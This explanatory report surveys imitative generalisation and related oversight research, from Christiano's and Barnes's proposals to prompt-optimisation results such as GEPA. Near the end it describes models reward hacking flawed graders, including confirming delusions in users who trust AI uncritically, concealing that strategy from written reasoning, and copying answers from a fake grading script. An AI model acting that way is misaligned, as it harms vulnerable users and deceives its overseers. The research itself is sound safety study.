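A model that does well on average can still make rare, catastrophic mistakes. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N further questions from the same pool. Suppose it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his scheme doesn't solve this problem. He meant it to give people enough knowledge to tell whether an answer is bad. He also expected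 an image classifier built this way to remain vulnerable to images altered slightly to fool it.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked whether the model that imitates people's judgements might itself store facts about the data, so that z would not need to contain them. This would resemble the leakage in concept bottlenecks. Christiano replied that the model learns only to predict what a person would say after reading z, so storing extra facts about the data would not improve its score. That removes one reason for leakage, but the model will make errors in imitating people, and a search over many texts may find one that scores well because of those errors. Retraining the model on the texts the search is considering should reduce this risk.

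A text that passes these tests can still be incomplete. If people who read z recover only 60% of a network's advantage over people who haven't read it, developers must choose between a weaker system that they understand and a stronger one that they don't. If they choose the stronger one, the overseers lack part of what they need to judge its plans. Supervising a model this way therefore requires readers to recover nearly all of the advantage, at least for knowledge that could make a plan dangerous.

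Christiano thought the simplest version, with a few pages of background material, would not forecast even as well as a person who had spent years practising on the same data. The instruction sheet for chick sexing had the same limitation.

### Why a text may not be enough

To do better, Christiano imagined z as a whole library about the world, perhaps trillions of words long. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 33,000 years to read one trillion. He therefore wanted models to help people use a text too long for them to read. In debate, two models argue about what z implies for a question, quoting short passages to a human judge. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and gives them to models trained in the same way to answer.

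The text might not exist in written form. Instead, another model could produce any word of it on request. Christiano doubted that this would work for one continuous text and preferred a tree in which each complex statement is broken down into simpler ones until a person can read them.

Finding the text is a separate problem. Words can't change by small amounts, so a search over text has no gradient, the calculation used in training to determine which way to shift each weight. Barnes suggested having people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate how they do it. Even if an excellent text exists, a poor search may never find it, and that failure wouldn't show that words can't express what the model learned.

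Barnes considers the limits of language the biggest problem. It isn't clear that words can convey some kinds of knowledge at a reasonable length, and a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would certainly be extremely long. Even dog breeds are probably much easier to teach with examples than with explanations. Diagrams could help with dogs because people are good at seeing, but she finds it much less clear how to help someone understand instructions about how proteins fold.

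### Words attached to a network

Her alternative is to let z be a neural network with written annotations. A certain neuron might be annotated as indicating a dog's ears, and the final output as indicating a husky. The search would adjust the weights and annotations together. A labeller who accepted the annotations could run the network on a new photograph and use its intermediate results, such as a fluffy coat and pointed ears, to choose a label.

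Barnes explains the advantage of annotated circuits with the example of a blind person labelling pictures. With instructions in words alone, this person would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are and combining them into shapes. The text would be enormous and the work very hard. With annotated circuits that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, the person needs only the results and what they mean, because the network does the part of the task that is hard to put into words.

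This works only if the annotations are true. A snow detector mislabeled "husky detector" would perform just as well on the original photographs. Barnes hopes the prior would rule this out, because a person examining the network would see a snow signal activate the husky output without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. That check requires an accurate label for the snow signal, which could be difficult to produce, since even high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons contain errors.

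Annotating a network also leaves some of its knowledge unexplained. The blind labeller learns that the picture contains floppy ears but not how the network recognises them. This may not matter for labelling dogs, but it would if an overseer needed the unexplained part. Barnes compares imitative generalisation with Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network on the task. In Microscope AI, people start with an ordinary network and try to make it understandable, whereas imitative generalisation searches directly among objects that people can understand. Both need an understandable object that contains the knowledge, and Barnes leaves open whether one exists for any given network.

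### From a library to a set of weights

Christiano first thought that text was in some sense universal, though it might need to be many orders of magnitude longer than the network it replaced. About a year later, he had largely given up this view. In a reply below his original post, he reasoned that a network's weights already condense the training data and that z has to compete only with the weights. He therefore expected z to be about the same size as the weights, and thought that a competitive z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He wondered whether the proposal partly restated the original problem.

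Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger returned to the question in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), where Irving called weights a likely endpoint for z, the text meant to hold what the model learned. If so, the overseer would understand z no better than a printout of ResNet's weights.

Christiano's argument is about size and competitiveness, and it doesn't prove that every useful z must resemble weights. The modular addition network's method, for example, fits in a paragraph. An overseer might also need only the knowledge relevant to a particular danger. But a developer who wants a text to match a general-purpose model on every task can't include only the parts that are easy to state.

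### Patterns that disappear when people read in pieces

Debate and amplification would let each person read only a small part of z, but a text can have properties that no small part reveals. For example, any two of the sentences "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" can be true together, but all three can't. If three people each read a different pair, none of them will find anything wrong, even though the whole text has a probability of zero.

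The same thing can happen with statistical relations. Let A and B be the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. Let C be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise (exclusive or, or xor). The four possible outcomes each have probability 1/4.

| A | B | C = A xor B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations appears once, as if the values came from two unrelated coins. But any two values determine the third. Someone who knew only the pairs and assumed no further connection would put the chance of three 1s at 1/8, when it is 0. If C were instead 1 only when A and B matched, every pair would look the same, but the chance of three 1s would be 1/4.

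Reading three statements at a time reveals this pattern but misses similar patterns among four. If n coin tosses are recorded as 0s and 1s, and one more value records whether the number of 1s is odd, then any n of these n + 1 values look unrelated. Larger groups also quickly become too numerous to check, as combinations of cues do.

This matters for judging whether z is plausible and for passing on what a model has learned. A model might learn that a payment is suspicious only when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, neither alone helps identify fraud, so a reader told about each one separately would learn nothing useful.

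The coin example is extreme, and many real dependencies are partly visible in pairs. If a debater finds the three contradictory sentences about ages, a judge can also confirm the problem in seconds. Finding them among trillions of words is hard, and so is knowing that no such group remains.

Irving and his colleagues also doubted that a large text would divide neatly into parts that people could judge separately. They imagined a model generating statements that change gradually from a description of a husky to one of ripe tomatoes. Each statement is closely related to the next, but the first and last are unrelated. No boundary separates related statements from unrelated ones, and a statement may depend on very many neighbours. Readers would therefore need a simplifying assumption about how the parts fit together, and that assumption could be wrong.

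### Acting safely with an incomplete text

In a comment on a later discussion of these problems, Irving saw two ways to stay safe if people can understand only a simplified account of what a model has learned.

One option is to show that the difference between the account and the model's full knowledge is smaller than the safety margin. Suppose the readable account implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure and developers are willing to accept 1 in 1,000. The unread part could then raise the risk by up to 9 in 10,000. But developers would need evidence that it raises the risk by no more than that, without being able to read it. The weak guarantees from the shorter proofs about small networks suggest that this will be hard.

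The other approach is to restrict the model so that it acts only on knowledge that people can read. The text could then omit some of what the model learned without hiding a reason for its actions, though the model would lose any abilities that depended on the omitted knowledge. This requires a method for getting models to report truthfully what they know, a research problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. It also requires a way to confirm that unreadable information has no effect on what the model does. The leakage in the bird classifiers shows how hard it could be to confirm this.

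Some later research aims to avoid the need for a human reader. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes plans for programs that use a network's weights to estimate some property of its behaviour, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate without waiting for a failure in tests, which would help with rare cases like the one Kokotajlo raised. If this worked, weights could serve as the complete description of a model without people having to understand them. However, ARC says its plan still needs such general estimators, and an estimate of one danger would not give overseers the rest of the model's knowledge.

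### Searching over text has become easier

Barnes's worry about searching without a gradient is less serious now that language models can read a record of failures and propose better instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to improve prompts, the written instructions a language model receives with each task. The method has four steps.

1. A model attempts several tasks with the current prompt.
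2. Another model reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and revises the prompt.
3. If the revision does better on the same tasks, a program tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
4. The program picks a prompt from the pool to revise next, favouring those that hold the best score on many individual tasks.

It is useful to keep several prompts because further edits may not improve the one with the best average score. A prompt that does unusually well on a few tasks may contain a lesson the others lack.

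The researchers compared this search, GEPA, with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, while GEPA changed only the prompts. The last column gives the recovered share, which is the gain from the prompts divided by the gain from training, with the trained model as the ceiling.

| Task | Starting score | After weight training | With GEPA's prompts | Recovered share |
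|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 20 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | – |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 5.1 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 1.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 0.44 |
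| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 2.6 |

On average, the search used about a sixth as many attempts as training. But shares far above 1 mean that the trained model's score was a poor upper limit, as the professionals' score was for chick sexing. Training had improved the HotpotQA score by only one point, so the share of 20 reflects the small gain from training more than the quality of the text.

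How much a prompt can capture also depends on the task. One of GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA includes an instruction to look for documents that the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first search returns a description of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Rule-like knowledge of this kind is easy to write down. On competition mathematics, where the useful knowledge may be harder to turn into general advice, the prompt recovered less than half of the gain from training.

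Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about text alone in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, although Agrawal is one of the researchers. They say better prompts typically can't match the gains from changing weights, and they combine the two. In each cycle, the model trains for several steps with a fixed set of prompts, then GEPA revises the prompts to suit the changed model. They fitted curves to the results to estimate where each method would level off.

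| Task | Weights alone | Weights and prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking difficult claims | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These ceilings are partly extrapolations, but the combination also reached the same scores with up to 70% less change in the model's behaviour, measured by the divergence between its output probabilities and those of the original model. Some of the adaptation had evidently moved from the weights into text that people can read. Because the weights and prompts adapted to each other, the prompts alone show only part of what the model learned, and the 70% figure does not measure the size of that part.

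Other methods come closer to the search Barnes described. According to *RLPE* (2026), the Prompt-MII system learns from many datasets how to write instructions from labelled examples. *GFlowPO* (2026) treats prompt search as posterior inference, which combines a prior with evidence. Christiano's objective has the same form. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) replaces repeated search with a single analysis of a fixed collection of earlier attempts. The search can still fail, and *p1* (2026) reports that its success depends on how the scores vary.

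### When a model reads the text instead of a person

None of these results shows that imitative generalisation works. The comparison is this report's own and applies to only one part of the proposal, the search for a useful text. In GEPA, a language model reads the prompt and a program scores the results. No person judges whether the instructions are plausible or has to perform the task with them. The model also has its own knowledge, so a short prompt may rely on abilities that a human reader lacks.

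Some evidence suggests that the prompts work through their ordinary meaning. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points. This was about 74% of the 12.2-point gain from prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini. If the prompts had relied on associations specific to Qwen3-8B, they probably would not have transferred so well.

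People can also use such prompts to find out what training rewards. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues built three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, so that a model could score well by exploiting the flaw (reward hacking). One task rewarded the model for encouraging users' delusions, but only if the users had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. GEPA's prompt plainly told the model to check each user's history and decide whether to confirm or reject the belief. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they treated the two kinds of users differently.

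Removing the harmful instructions from the prompts generally reduced reward hacking and improved performance on what the researchers wanted. This is close to the supervision Christiano had in mind, in which people inspect a written strategy before a model uses it.

In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a trained model closed part of the gap, so its earlier search had missed some strategies that could be put into words. Biddulph and colleagues think other strategies may be inherently difficult to express.

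A prompt may also omit a strategy that the model already follows without instructions. In an early version of one task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work but often didn't, even before GEPA had changed the prompt, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to skip the criticism. A prompt that works for a model contains only the instructions the model needed, so it can be a very incomplete account of what the model does. Imitative generalisation would not have this weakness, because its text has to supply whatever people are missing.

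Even text that people can read may affect a model in ways they don't expect. After Biddulph and colleagues removed the main description of a hack, the remaining wording sometimes still caused the hack. In one task, describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it more likely to copy a wrong answer from a fake grading script.

Agrawal and colleagues gave a stronger example when they used GEPA to make a prompt worse without removing anything the model needed. The new prompt added trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. A person could understand every sentence of that prompt and still have no reason to expect such a large drop.
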